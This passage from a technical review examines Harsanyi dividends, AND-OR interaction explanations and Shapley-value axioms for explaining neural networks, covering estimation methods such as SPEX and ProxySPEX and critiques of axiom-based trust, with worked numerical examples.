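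To avoid the many dividends that a simple OR produces, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* introduced explanations that use both ANDs and ORs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes how this works. Each output is split into two parts,

v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + γ(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − γ(S),

with a free number γ(S) for every S. The AND interactions are the dividends of v_and. The OR interactions are the numbers that express v_or as a sum of ORs, as in the earlier table that compared the two forms.

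Every choice of γ reproduces all the outputs exactly, so exact reconstruction no longer determines a unique explanation. Setting γ(S) = v(S)/2 puts everything into the AND part and gives the ordinary dividends, while γ(S) = −v(S)/2 puts everything into the OR part. Infinitely many mixtures lie between these extremes, because the explanation now contains twice as many numbers as the 2ⁿ outputs it is computed from.

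For two words, the effect of an OR equals the sum of the separate effects minus the effect of an AND. We can therefore add any number c to both the AND and the OR and subtract c from each word without changing an output. Choosing c = 4 for "not good" gives a second explanation:

| What has to be present | ANDs only | With an OR |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (always added) | 1 | 1 |
| "not" | −2 | −6 |
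| "good" | 4 | 0 |
| both words | −6 | −2 |
| at least one of the words | 0 | 4 |

Both columns give 1 for the masked input, −1 for "not", 5 for "good" and −3 for "not good". But "good" has a positive effect of its own in the first column and none in the second.

Researchers choose γ by minimising a loss like that of LASSO, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. In this example, the absolute values add up to 13 in both columns, and every value of c between 0 and 4 gives the same total. Both columns also have four non-zero numbers, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other.

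The search for the simplest split also breaks linearity. For example, one model might output −1 if at least one of two words is present, while a second outputs 1 if the first word is present and a third outputs 1 if the second word is present. Each can be explained by a single effect. Their sum outputs 1 only when both words are present, so its simplest explanation is a single AND effect. Adding the three explanations instead gives an OR effect and two single-word effects.

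To deal with noise, the same method subtracts a small adjustable number δ(S) from each output before splitting it. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) uses the same correction. Both papers print +γ in each part, but the parts add up to the corrected output only if one sign is a minus. Even with the sign fixed, the explanation reproduces the corrected outputs rather than the network's own. Its accuracy depends on the size of the corrections, which the axioms don't limit.

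### Estimating interactions among hundreds of inputs

Running a network on every masked input is impossible for a review of several hundred words. If only K dividends are non-zero, one can in principle find them with far fewer runs. *Learning to Understand* (2024) presents an algorithm that needs a number of runs proportional to Kn, or to Kt log n if no interaction involves more than t variables. But *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this algorithm fails in practice because the conversion to dividends amplifies noise.

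They use the Fourier transform instead, which writes the output as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all subsets T of N.

The output for S is a sum that adds the coefficient F(T) if S contains an even number of members of T and subtracts it if the number is odd. Each coefficient is an average of all 2ⁿ outputs with plus and minus signs, so independent errors of size s in the outputs give it an error of only s/2^(n/2). For ten variables, that is 1/32 of the error in a single output, while the dividend of all ten has 32 times the error in a single output.

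The length of an explanation depends on which of these forms it uses. The table gives the number of non-zero terms, including any constant, for three functions of three words. Parity is 1 if an even number of words is present and −1 otherwise.

| Function | Dividends (sum of ANDs) | Sum of ORs | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all three | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| OR of all three | 7 | 1 | 8 |
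| Parity | 8 | 8 | 1 |

SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message sent over a noisy channel. In SPEX, the message identifies the sets with large coefficients. It handles about 1,000 input variables. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds the interaction between "never" and "fails", whereas methods that score each word separately give both words a positive score. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, its most important three-sentence interaction was between the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

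SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 variables. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces this roughly tenfold. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues run the network on randomly masked inputs and train gradient boosted trees to predict the network's outputs. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough on the two tasks where they tested how many to keep. They also refit the coefficients if doing so improves the predictions, a step that Ren and colleagues avoided with dividends.

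The trees work well when large interactions come with large interactions among their subsets. Butler and colleagues found that the trees do worse when a function has few interactions but lacks this structure. To check for the structure, they removed one variable at a time from the sets with the largest Fourier coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting subsets also had coefficients among the largest. This doesn't show that the network's dividends have the same structure. A single AND of three words has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset, so it would score 100% on this check despite having only one non-zero dividend.

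Both methods are judged by how well they predict outputs on randomly masked inputs, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The shortened explanation of "not very good" at the start of this section has an R² of about 0.78 over its eight inputs. ProxySPEX improved on scores for single variables by about 15% to 25% on average. For a review of 256 words, its largest tests used 16,384 runs, while an exact calculation would need 2²⁵⁶.

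One can convert the estimated coefficients into dividends with

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all T that contain S.

For "not good" in the running example, F is −1.375 for the pair and −0.125 for the full phrase, so the pair's dividend is 4 × (−1.375 − 0.125) = −6. Kang and colleagues consider this conversion straightforward, and it is exact for the fitted function. But it multiplies an error in a single coefficient by 4 in the dividend of a pair and by 32 in that of a set of five. If one kept every noisy coefficient, the error in I(S) would again be 2^(|S|/2) · s. The protection against noise therefore comes from discarding most of the coefficients, which is safe only if the discarded ones are close to zero.

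A good R² also doesn't guarantee accurate dividends, because the two depend on different inputs. With 100 words, a random mask keeps about 50 and almost never fewer than 30, but the dividend of a pair uses only inputs that keep two words or fewer. Calculating that dividend from the fitted function therefore relies on predictions for inputs with far fewer words than almost all those used for fitting and testing.

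### What pruning removes

In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined which interactions a network loses when some of its parameters are pruned. They used AND-OR explanations and counted an interaction as preserved if it remained in the explanation with the same sign. Low-order interactions involve one to three variables, and high-order interactions involve four or more. The table shows their results for two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, with preserved shares weighted by interaction size.

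| Parameters removed (ResNet-56; VGG-19) | Accuracy | Low-order interactions preserved | High-order interactions preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 14.6%; 59.8% | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| up to 39.7%; 77.4% | falls to about 10% | 10% | 1% |
| up to 50.2%; 99.2% | about 10% | 10% | 1% |

In the first row, the networks lost most of their high-order interactions without losing accuracy. The positive and negative effects of the removed interactions almost cancelled, so their net effect was about 4% of their total size. In tests on twelve other networks, including four language models, low-order interactions were more likely than high-order ones to appear in a second network trained on the test data.

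Li and colleagues conclude that losing low-order interactions directly causes the drop in accuracy. The evidence doesn't establish that direction of causation, because interactions are calculated from the network's outputs. When accuracy falls to 10%, chance level for ten classes, the outputs have changed drastically, so the interactions must change too.

The first row, where accuracy survived, is more informative, and the noise calculation suggests a partial explanation. If pruning changes each output slightly and independently, it changes an ordinary dividend of order two by about twice that amount and one of order eight by about 16 times that amount. High-order dividends could then change a lot while the network's answers stay the same. Li and colleagues say there is still no rigorous proof of why low-order interactions are more robust.

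The cancellation also affects the sparsity theorem, which Li and colleagues cite as proof that 50 to 150 interactions suffice to explain an output. The theorem's limit depends on how much the dividends cancel. If only 4% remained after cancellation at some order, the limit for that order would be 25 times as high as without cancellation. Their figure combines several orders and includes ORs, so it can't be applied directly to the theorem. But it suggests that strong cancellation, which Ren, Gao and colleagues treat as an extreme case, may be common among high-order interactions.

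## Does satisfying the axioms make an explanation trustworthy?

The proofs show that the dividend satisfies the axioms, but trusting an explanation for that reason takes a longer argument:

1. A good explanation must have certain properties.
2. The Harsanyi dividend has those properties.
3. No other measure has all of them.
4. The dividend is therefore the right measure, not an arbitrary formula.

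Algebra can't settle whether a good explanation must have these properties, or whether an equally reasonable list would lead to a different measure.

### Where the argument comes from

Ren and colleagues use this argument to reject numbers fitted only to the network's outputs. They add that such numbers usually lack support for their physical meaning. *BSED* (2023), a paper on explaining programs that detect objects in images, explicitly states that explanations must satisfy certain axioms to be meaningful and reliable.

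Two methods from 2017 made this reasoning popular. SHAP gives each variable its Shapley value, usually filling in missing variables with values from the data. Integrated Gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values and adds up each variable's effect on the output along the way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that people often justify these methods by proving that they satisfy linearity and completeness (another name for efficiency). Researchers have applied the methods to clinical trials, intensive care and cancer diagnosis.

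Ren and colleagues contrast fitted effects with dividends, but the two differ only when the explanation has to be short. If a program fits one number to every set of variables and reaches zero error on all masked inputs, those numbers are the dividends, because no others reconstruct the outputs. The shortened explanation of "not very good" in the previous section kept 1 for the masked output, 4 for "good" and −6 for "not good". Its squared errors over the eight inputs add up to 17. Refitting the three numbers changes them to 0, 6 and −7.5 and reduces the total to 10.5.

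The refitted numbers predict better, but −7.5 includes the average influence of "very", while −6 depends on only four outputs, which anyone can check by running the network. This is a good reason not to refit, but it comes from the definition of the dividend, not from the axioms. The shortened list no longer satisfies several of those axioms.

### Axioms borrowed from the Shapley value

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a weaker version of the argument in *INTER*. They study models that answer questions about images, with the image and the text prompt as the only two players. They write that analyses based on the dividend are more trustworthy because the dividend is associated with the Shapley value, which satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry.

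The Shapley value is a weighted sum of Harsanyi dividends, but this doesn't show that the dividend satisfies the Shapley value's axioms. The Banzhaf value is also a weighted sum of dividends, and it fails efficiency, so the same reasoning would imply that the dividend fails efficiency too. The dividend does satisfy the four axioms in their versions for sets, but only the proofs about the dividend itself establish this.

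The study also makes little use of the axioms. Dong and colleagues measure the dividend of the image and prompt together for each word that a model generates. Its average absolute value ranges from 0.06 to 2.10 across four models and two benchmarks, and they take any value above zero as evidence that the models use interactions. This is a weak test, because the average is above zero unless the separate effects of the image and prompt add up exactly to their joint effect for every word.

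Their other results are better evidence. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, answers with larger dividends were more often correct. A method that uses the dividend to help choose the next word improved benchmark results by up to 3.4% on average over the best earlier method. These results would support using the measure even if it satisfied none of the axioms.

### What each axiom is worth to a user

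Shapley designed his axioms for dividing a payoff. Someone who uses a network may instead want to predict its output on another input, find out why it fails or contest a decision. The table compares what the axioms offer in the two settings.

| Axiom | When dividing a payoff | When explaining a network |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares use up the whole payoff | The numbers account for the output on the intact input |
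| Linearity | Partners can settle two ventures separately or together | We can combine the explanations of models whose outputs we add |
| Dummy | A player who always adds the same amount receives that amount | A non-zero interaction shows that a variable's effect depends on context |
| Symmetry and anonymity | Equal contributors receive equal shares | The numbering of the variables doesn't affect the result |
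| Recursive | No direct use | The numbers show how one variable changes another's effect |
| Interaction distribution | No direct use | An effect that needs several variables isn't blamed on one of them |

Interaction distribution helps someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose a loan model lowers an applicant's score by 6 only when the applicant has both a short employment history and a recent move, and the baseline represents a long history and no move. The dividend assigns −6 to the pair, so the applicant can see that changing either fact would remove the whole penalty. The Shapley value of each fact is −3, which wrongly suggests that changing one would remove only half of it.

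Efficiency is harder to defend. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, see no reason to expect variable importance to be additive, especially when the variables interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that the number doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance.

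Both objections are weaker against the dividend. It gives each interaction its own number, so efficiency doesn't force interactions into the scores for single variables. A dividend also has a definite meaning. If a set's dividend is 7.2, the output on the input that keeps only that set is 7.2 higher than the sum of the dividends of its smaller subsets, though a user may not care about that input.

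An axiom can be useful for one task and unhelpful for another. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a game in which the payoff is how well a model fits the data. If that payoff is a total over all examples, linearity is convenient because the Shapley values for two data sets add up to those for the pooled data.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) considers methods that select a few variables instead of scoring all of them. For these methods, symmetry requires only that swapping a selected variable for an interchangeable one leaves the selection equally good. So a selection can include "good" and leave out a perfect synonym, which is often what the user wants, whereas a scoring method that satisfies symmetry must give both words the same score. The corresponding axioms for selection don't single out one method.

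### Copies of a variable

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong when a rule for dividing payoffs is applied to redundant data. Its example has three variables, A, B and C, where C always equals B. Variables are treated as absent by averaging the model's output over examples that match the input on the variables kept, so keeping C reveals B even when B is absent.

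Suppose A and B are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model outputs 12 times their product. For the input A = B = 1, the average output is 0 if we know only one of the two values and 12 if we know both. With A and B as the players, each has a Shapley value of 6. If we add a copy of B, called C, as a third player, A's value rises to 8, while B and C get 2 each. A now looks four times as important as B, although the model and the input haven't changed.

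The same numbers appear in the glove game, which *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations* (Nizri, Azaria and Hazon) uses as an example of a division that can seem unfair. One person has a right glove and two others each have a left glove. A pair is worth $12 and a single glove is worth nothing. The Shapley value gives the owner of the right glove $8 and the other two $2 each. This division can be defended because the right glove is scarce and either left glove will complete the pair. But scarcity is no reason to raise A's score, because copies of a data column don't compete for a share of anything.

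Kumar and colleagues point out that this matters for fairness audits. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is a perfect stand-in for it, an auditor who includes C will report a different score for B than one who leaves C out.

The dividends are more stable. The dividend of A and B together is 12 with or without C, because it depends only on outputs for subsets of those two variables. Adding C creates a second dividend of 12 for A and C, and one of −12 for all three, which reflects the redundancy between B and C. The explanation is longer, but an auditor can still see that B matters together with A.

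Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack on explanations by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that the explanation method creates. Suppose a model outputs −7 for an intact application where a fair model would output 3, and matches the fair model on every masked input. Compared with the fair model, only the dividend of the full set changes, by −10. With ten variables, this changes each Shapley value by −1. The axioms still hold, and the complete list of dividends shows an unusual effect that requires the whole application, but the list doesn't show that the protected attribute caused it.

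### Variables that don't affect the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. A variable is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set of variables whose values are enough to fix the model's output, whatever values the other variables take. Otherwise it is *irrelevant*. They show that a relevant variable can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value.

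A model with two binary variables is enough to see this. The input to explain is (1, 1):

| First variable | Second variable | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the first variable is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second one is. The second variable can't determine the output on its own, so the first is relevant and the second is irrelevant. If we represent a variable's absence by averaging over both of its values, the outputs are v(∅) = 1.5, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0.5 and v(12) = 1, which give dividends of 1.5, −0.5, −1 and 1. The Shapley value is then −0.5 + 1/2 = 0 for the relevant first variable and −1 + 1/2 = −0.5 for the irrelevant second one.

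With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are −1 and −2. The irrelevant variable still has the larger score, so the averaging does not cause the reversal. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for functions of any number of variables whose outputs are 0 or 1.

None of this violates the dummy axiom, because the second variable changes the output when the first is 0 and so isn't a null variable. Relevance depends on what fixes the output for this input, whereas the Shapley value averages over contexts in which the first variable is missing. One can therefore reply that the two measure different things.

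*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that scores that ignore relevance will mislead people however we interpret the scores. It also quotes a 2010 description of the dummy axiom, according to which a variable with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. The axiom covers only variables that have no influence in any context, but a reader may think it also covers variables that have no influence on this particular decision. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", on the grounds that some sets of variables shouldn't count when scoring a variable. That conclusion is too strong for users who want to know how the output differs from an average, but it is a fair warning about the usual description.

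The criticism affects a complete list of dividends less than it affects the Shapley values. The dividend of the second variable alone is −1, so a reader could still overestimate its role in the decision. But suppose a classifier outputs 0 or 1, and absent variables are averaged over all their possible values. For an input with output 1, a set S of variables fixes the output exactly when v(S) = 1, because the average is 1 only if every output is 1. The dividends of S and its subsets add up to v(S), so a reader can use them to find which variables are relevant. With more than two possible outputs, this can fail, because 1 is also the average of 0 and 2.

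### Redundancy and low scores

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that efficiency causes explanations to undervalue variables when interactions are negative. One of their examples is

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

where each variable is 1 if present and 0 if absent. They expect variable 8, which can produce 7 alone, to score higher than variable 4, which can produce only 4. But the Shapley value of variable 8 is 2.5 and that of variable 4 is 3.25, because variables 5, 6 and 7 can almost replace variable 8.

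A proposed score called Aggregated Positive Interactions adds a variable's effect on its own to a weighted average of its interactions with other variables, but replaces each negative interaction with 0. With this score, variable 8 gets 7 and variable 4 gets 4, which are also their dividends of order one. The dividend avoids the problem without giving up efficiency, because it assigns negative numbers to the redundant groups instead of deducting them from the scores of single variables.

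The Shapley values aren't obviously wrong here. Removing variable 8 from the intact input lowers the output by only 1, while removing variable 4 lowers it by 3. The order that Chang and colleagues expect correctly ranks what each variable can do alone, but not how much the output would drop without it.

Their rule also violates linearity. Suppose two variables have an interaction of 2 in one model and −2 in another. The rule adds 1 to each variable's score in the first model and nothing in the second. In the sum of the models the interaction is 0, so the rule adds nothing, although each variable's two separate scores together include an extra 1. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing negative interactions may misrepresent variables in tasks where a decrease in the output is meaningful, such as predicting a quantity.

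### Axioms about the model's function

Gevaert and Saeys consider game-theoretic axioms a poor guide to how a method behaves in practice, because methods that satisfy the same axioms can still contradict one another. Their own axioms, some of which appeared earlier, are about the model f. They call these *functional axioms*.

For example, suppose f is *additive* in variable i, meaning that it is the sum of a function of x_i and a function of the other variables. A user could reasonably demand that an explanation show no interactions between i and the other variables. The dummy axiom guarantees this with a fixed baseline, but not with the conditional distribution, because keeping i can then also change the average of the function of the other variables.

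A guarantee about the model f therefore needs one condition on how we represent absence and another on how we combine the outputs. Gevaert and Saeys derive sufficient conditions of this kind. Such a guarantee is more useful to an auditor than an axiom about v because it is about the model being audited.

Even with functional axioms, users still have to decide what an explanation is for. Some want a score for a variable that the model ignores but is correlated with one it uses. Kumar and colleagues point out that such scores can help detect proxies, as in redlining, where a neighbourhood stands in for race. Others object to crediting a variable that can't change the output, so no single axiom about f can satisfy both groups.

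### A different list and a different unique rule

If being the only rule to satisfy a list of axioms were a reason for trust, we would have to trust every rule that some plausible list singles out. The rule in *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) is a test case. It scores single variables, as SHAP does, but needs far fewer model outputs.

For each variable j, ESENSC averages two effects: adding j to the fully masked input and removing it from the intact one. This gives

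b_j = [ v(j) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N∖j) ] / 2.

These numbers usually don't add up to the change in output, v(N) − v(∅). ESENSC therefore divides the difference equally among the *active* variables, those for which at least one of the two effects isn't zero, and gives the others 0. In "not very good", the averages are −4.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to −0.5. The total should be −1, so ESENSC subtracts 1/6 from each. This gives −14/3, 4/3 and 7/3, which are also the Shapley values.

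Hiraki and colleagues prove that, for four or more variables, only ESENSC satisfies these five axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Null player: a variable that never changes the output gets 0.
- Pairwise interaction splitting: if all dividends of order three or more are 0, each variable gets its own dividend and half of the dividend of every pair it belongs to.
- Restricted differential marginality: take two variables that are active in both of two games with the same active variables. If the difference between the variables' contributions is the same in both games, the difference between their scores must be too.
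- Information parsimony: the rule may depend on at most 2n + 2 of the 2ⁿ outputs.

SHAP also satisfies the first four axioms. With three variables, 2n + 2 equals 2ⁿ, so information parsimony excludes nothing and SHAP satisfies all five. With ten variables, a rule may use only 22 of the 1,024 outputs, which excludes SHAP. A single limit on computation is therefore enough to change which rule uniquely satisfies the axioms.

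The new rule, ESENSC, can give strange results. Suppose the output rises by 12 when words 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and by 1 whenever word 4 is present. The Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 1. ESENSC starts from averages of 6, 6, 6 and 1, which exceed the total of 13 by 6, and subtracts 1.5 from each. Word 4 gets −0.5, even though it raises the output by 1 in every context. ESENSC therefore satisfies the null player axiom but not the stronger requirement that a variable which always adds the same amount gets that amount. It also violates linearity, because it gives 4, 4, 4 and 0 for the first effect alone and 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the second, and these do not add up to its values for both effects together.

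Anyone who considers that requirement essential has a reason to reject ESENSC, though being limited to 22 runs of a network is a reason to use it. Hiraki and colleagues also show that ESENSC stays close to exact SHAP on housing data. This is useful to people who want a substitute for SHAP that takes less computation, but it doesn't show which of the two rules gives the better explanation.

The dividend is in the same position. Linearity and interaction distribution uniquely determine it, but if we replace interaction distribution, which is a rule for ANDs, with the corresponding rule for ORs, the axioms determine different numbers, as an earlier section showed.

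### Questions that the explanation can't answer

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some widely used axioms can prevent an explanation from answering common questions. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one variable changes slightly, such as whether a somewhat higher credit score would raise or lower the output. The user has to choose between these two hypotheses using only the explanation's scores.

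Two measures describe how well the user's strategy does in the worst case. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of accepting the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability of accepting the second hypothesis among all models for which it is true. A user who ignores the explanation and accepts the second hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. If the scores are complete and linear, no strategy can achieve a sum above 1, so none can guarantee better results than guessing.

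Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier sections. If a model is a sum of single-variable functions, each variable's score must be the one its own function would give it. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, which is normally true of neural networks. The theorem doesn't apply if we know that the model is linear.

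One variable is enough to see the central problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

- f(z) = z.
- g(z) = 3z up to z = 0.5, and 2 − z after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the variable a score of 1 in each. But a small increase in z raises f and lowers g. The difference g − f has a score of 0, although its output falls by 2 for each unit increase in z. So increasing a variable can lower the output even if the variable's score is positive or 0.

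The theorem covers methods that give each variable one score, so it doesn't directly cover a list of 2ⁿ dividends. But the same problem arises with dividends, which are 0 and 1 for both f and g. In general, two models can agree on all 2ⁿ masked inputs, and so have the same dividends, but differ on every other input.

This is enough to extend the result. Suppose two models have the same dividends, but the first hypothesis is true of one and the second is true of the other. A user who sees these dividends chooses the second hypothesis with the same probability q for either model. The specificity is then at most 1 − q and the sensitivity at most q, so their sum is at most 1. Any other measure computed from the same outputs has the same limitation.

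The dividends do, however, give exact results for questions about masked inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that treats eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the result. Suppose a criterion has a dividend of −1 alone and 2 together with a second criterion, and belongs to no other set with a non-zero dividend. Its Shapley value is −1 + 2/2 = 0, but dropping it from the complete set of criteria lowers the result by 1. The study considers only whether to apply or drop each criterion, so the effect it misses can be calculated from the full list of dividends.

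The same is true of some questions about loans. If the baseline gives an applicant's savings after a planned deposit and their debt after a planned repayment, the dividends show what the deposit and repayment would do, separately or together. They don't show what a smaller deposit would do. The dividends of "not very good" also don't show how the network would respond if "great" replaced "good", because the researcher never ran it on "not very great".

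Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods fail on average as well as in the worst case, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight data sets. This partly answers the objection that a worst case over all possible models is too demanding a test. They recommend defining the question first and then running the model on relevant inputs. Researchers who calculate every dividend have already run the model on all the masked inputs, so they could also answer a question about those inputs by looking up v(S) in the table of outputs.

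*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines a different requirement, that explanations agree across equally good models. When variables are strongly correlated, two models with the same accuracy can rely on different ones. A single ranking can then be faithful to both models only if it leaves some variables unranked. The Harsanyi axioms don't require this agreement, so a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the data, and not just about one network, has to check for it separately. Ren and colleagues did this by comparing networks with different initial parameters.

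### What axioms can do

Axioms are still useful for finding faults. Hiraki and colleagues consider a rule that divides the change in output in proportion to each variable's separate effect. Suppose one variable alone changes the output by −3, another by 2, and both together by 1. The rule gives 3 to the variable that lowers the output and −2 to the one that raises it. Checking efficiency doesn't expose this error, because the scores add up to 1, but explicitly requiring the scores to preserve the order of the separate effects does. Hiraki and colleagues also found that an early version of ESENSC gave nonzero scores to variables that never change the output, and they corrected it.

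Stated axioms also let readers check a paper's claims. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores sets of pixels with the help of Harsanyi dividends, and claims that the method satisfies all nine axioms it lists. One axiom requires that scores never be negative. Another is linearity, including multiplication by a constant. If a set has a score of 5 and we multiply the model's output by −1, linearity requires a score of −5, which the first axiom forbids. The method takes absolute values, so the score stays at 5 and linearity fails. A reader can discover this without running any experiments, which wouldn't be possible if the paper had claimed only that its explanations were sensible.

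Reconstruction helps protect against selective reporting. If a company changed the −6 for "not good" in a complete list of dividends to hide it, the list would give the wrong output for at least one masked input, and an auditor with access to the network could find the mismatch. The auditor can check what the network does on masked inputs this way, but not whether those inputs are the right ones to examine.

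Experiments can't easily replace axioms either. Gevaert and Saeys point out that researchers have proposed many metrics for the quality of an explanation, and that which explanation scores best depends on the metric. An axiom at least means the same thing on every data set.

There is also some evidence that decompositions based on axioms persuade people. Nizri and colleagues split a game into simple parts and show how to divide the payoff of each. Each part is an interaction function whose constant is a dividend. In the glove game, for example, one part is worth $12 and requires both the right glove and the first left glove. The owners of these gloves contribute equally and the third person contributes nothing, so the owners get $6 each.

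In the main experiment, 630 people rated how fair the Shapley division was in three-player games, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the game split into parts, with a short verbal explanation, gave an average rating of 5.32. People gave lower ratings when they saw no explanation, a general description of the Shapley value or a different way of splitting the game. Ratings were about as high when people saw the parts without the verbal explanation, so the decomposition itself seems to have raised them.

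The experiment measured whether participants accepted the divisions, not whether they understood them well enough to predict a coalition's payoff. All the divisions they rated in the main experiment were Shapley divisions, so we don't know whether a similar presentation would have made a worse division seem fair. The games were also much simpler than a neural network. Average ratings were lower for the three games whose decompositions mixed positive and negative parts, which the researchers suggest may have confused people. Explanations of networks often contain such mixtures, including the one for "not very good".
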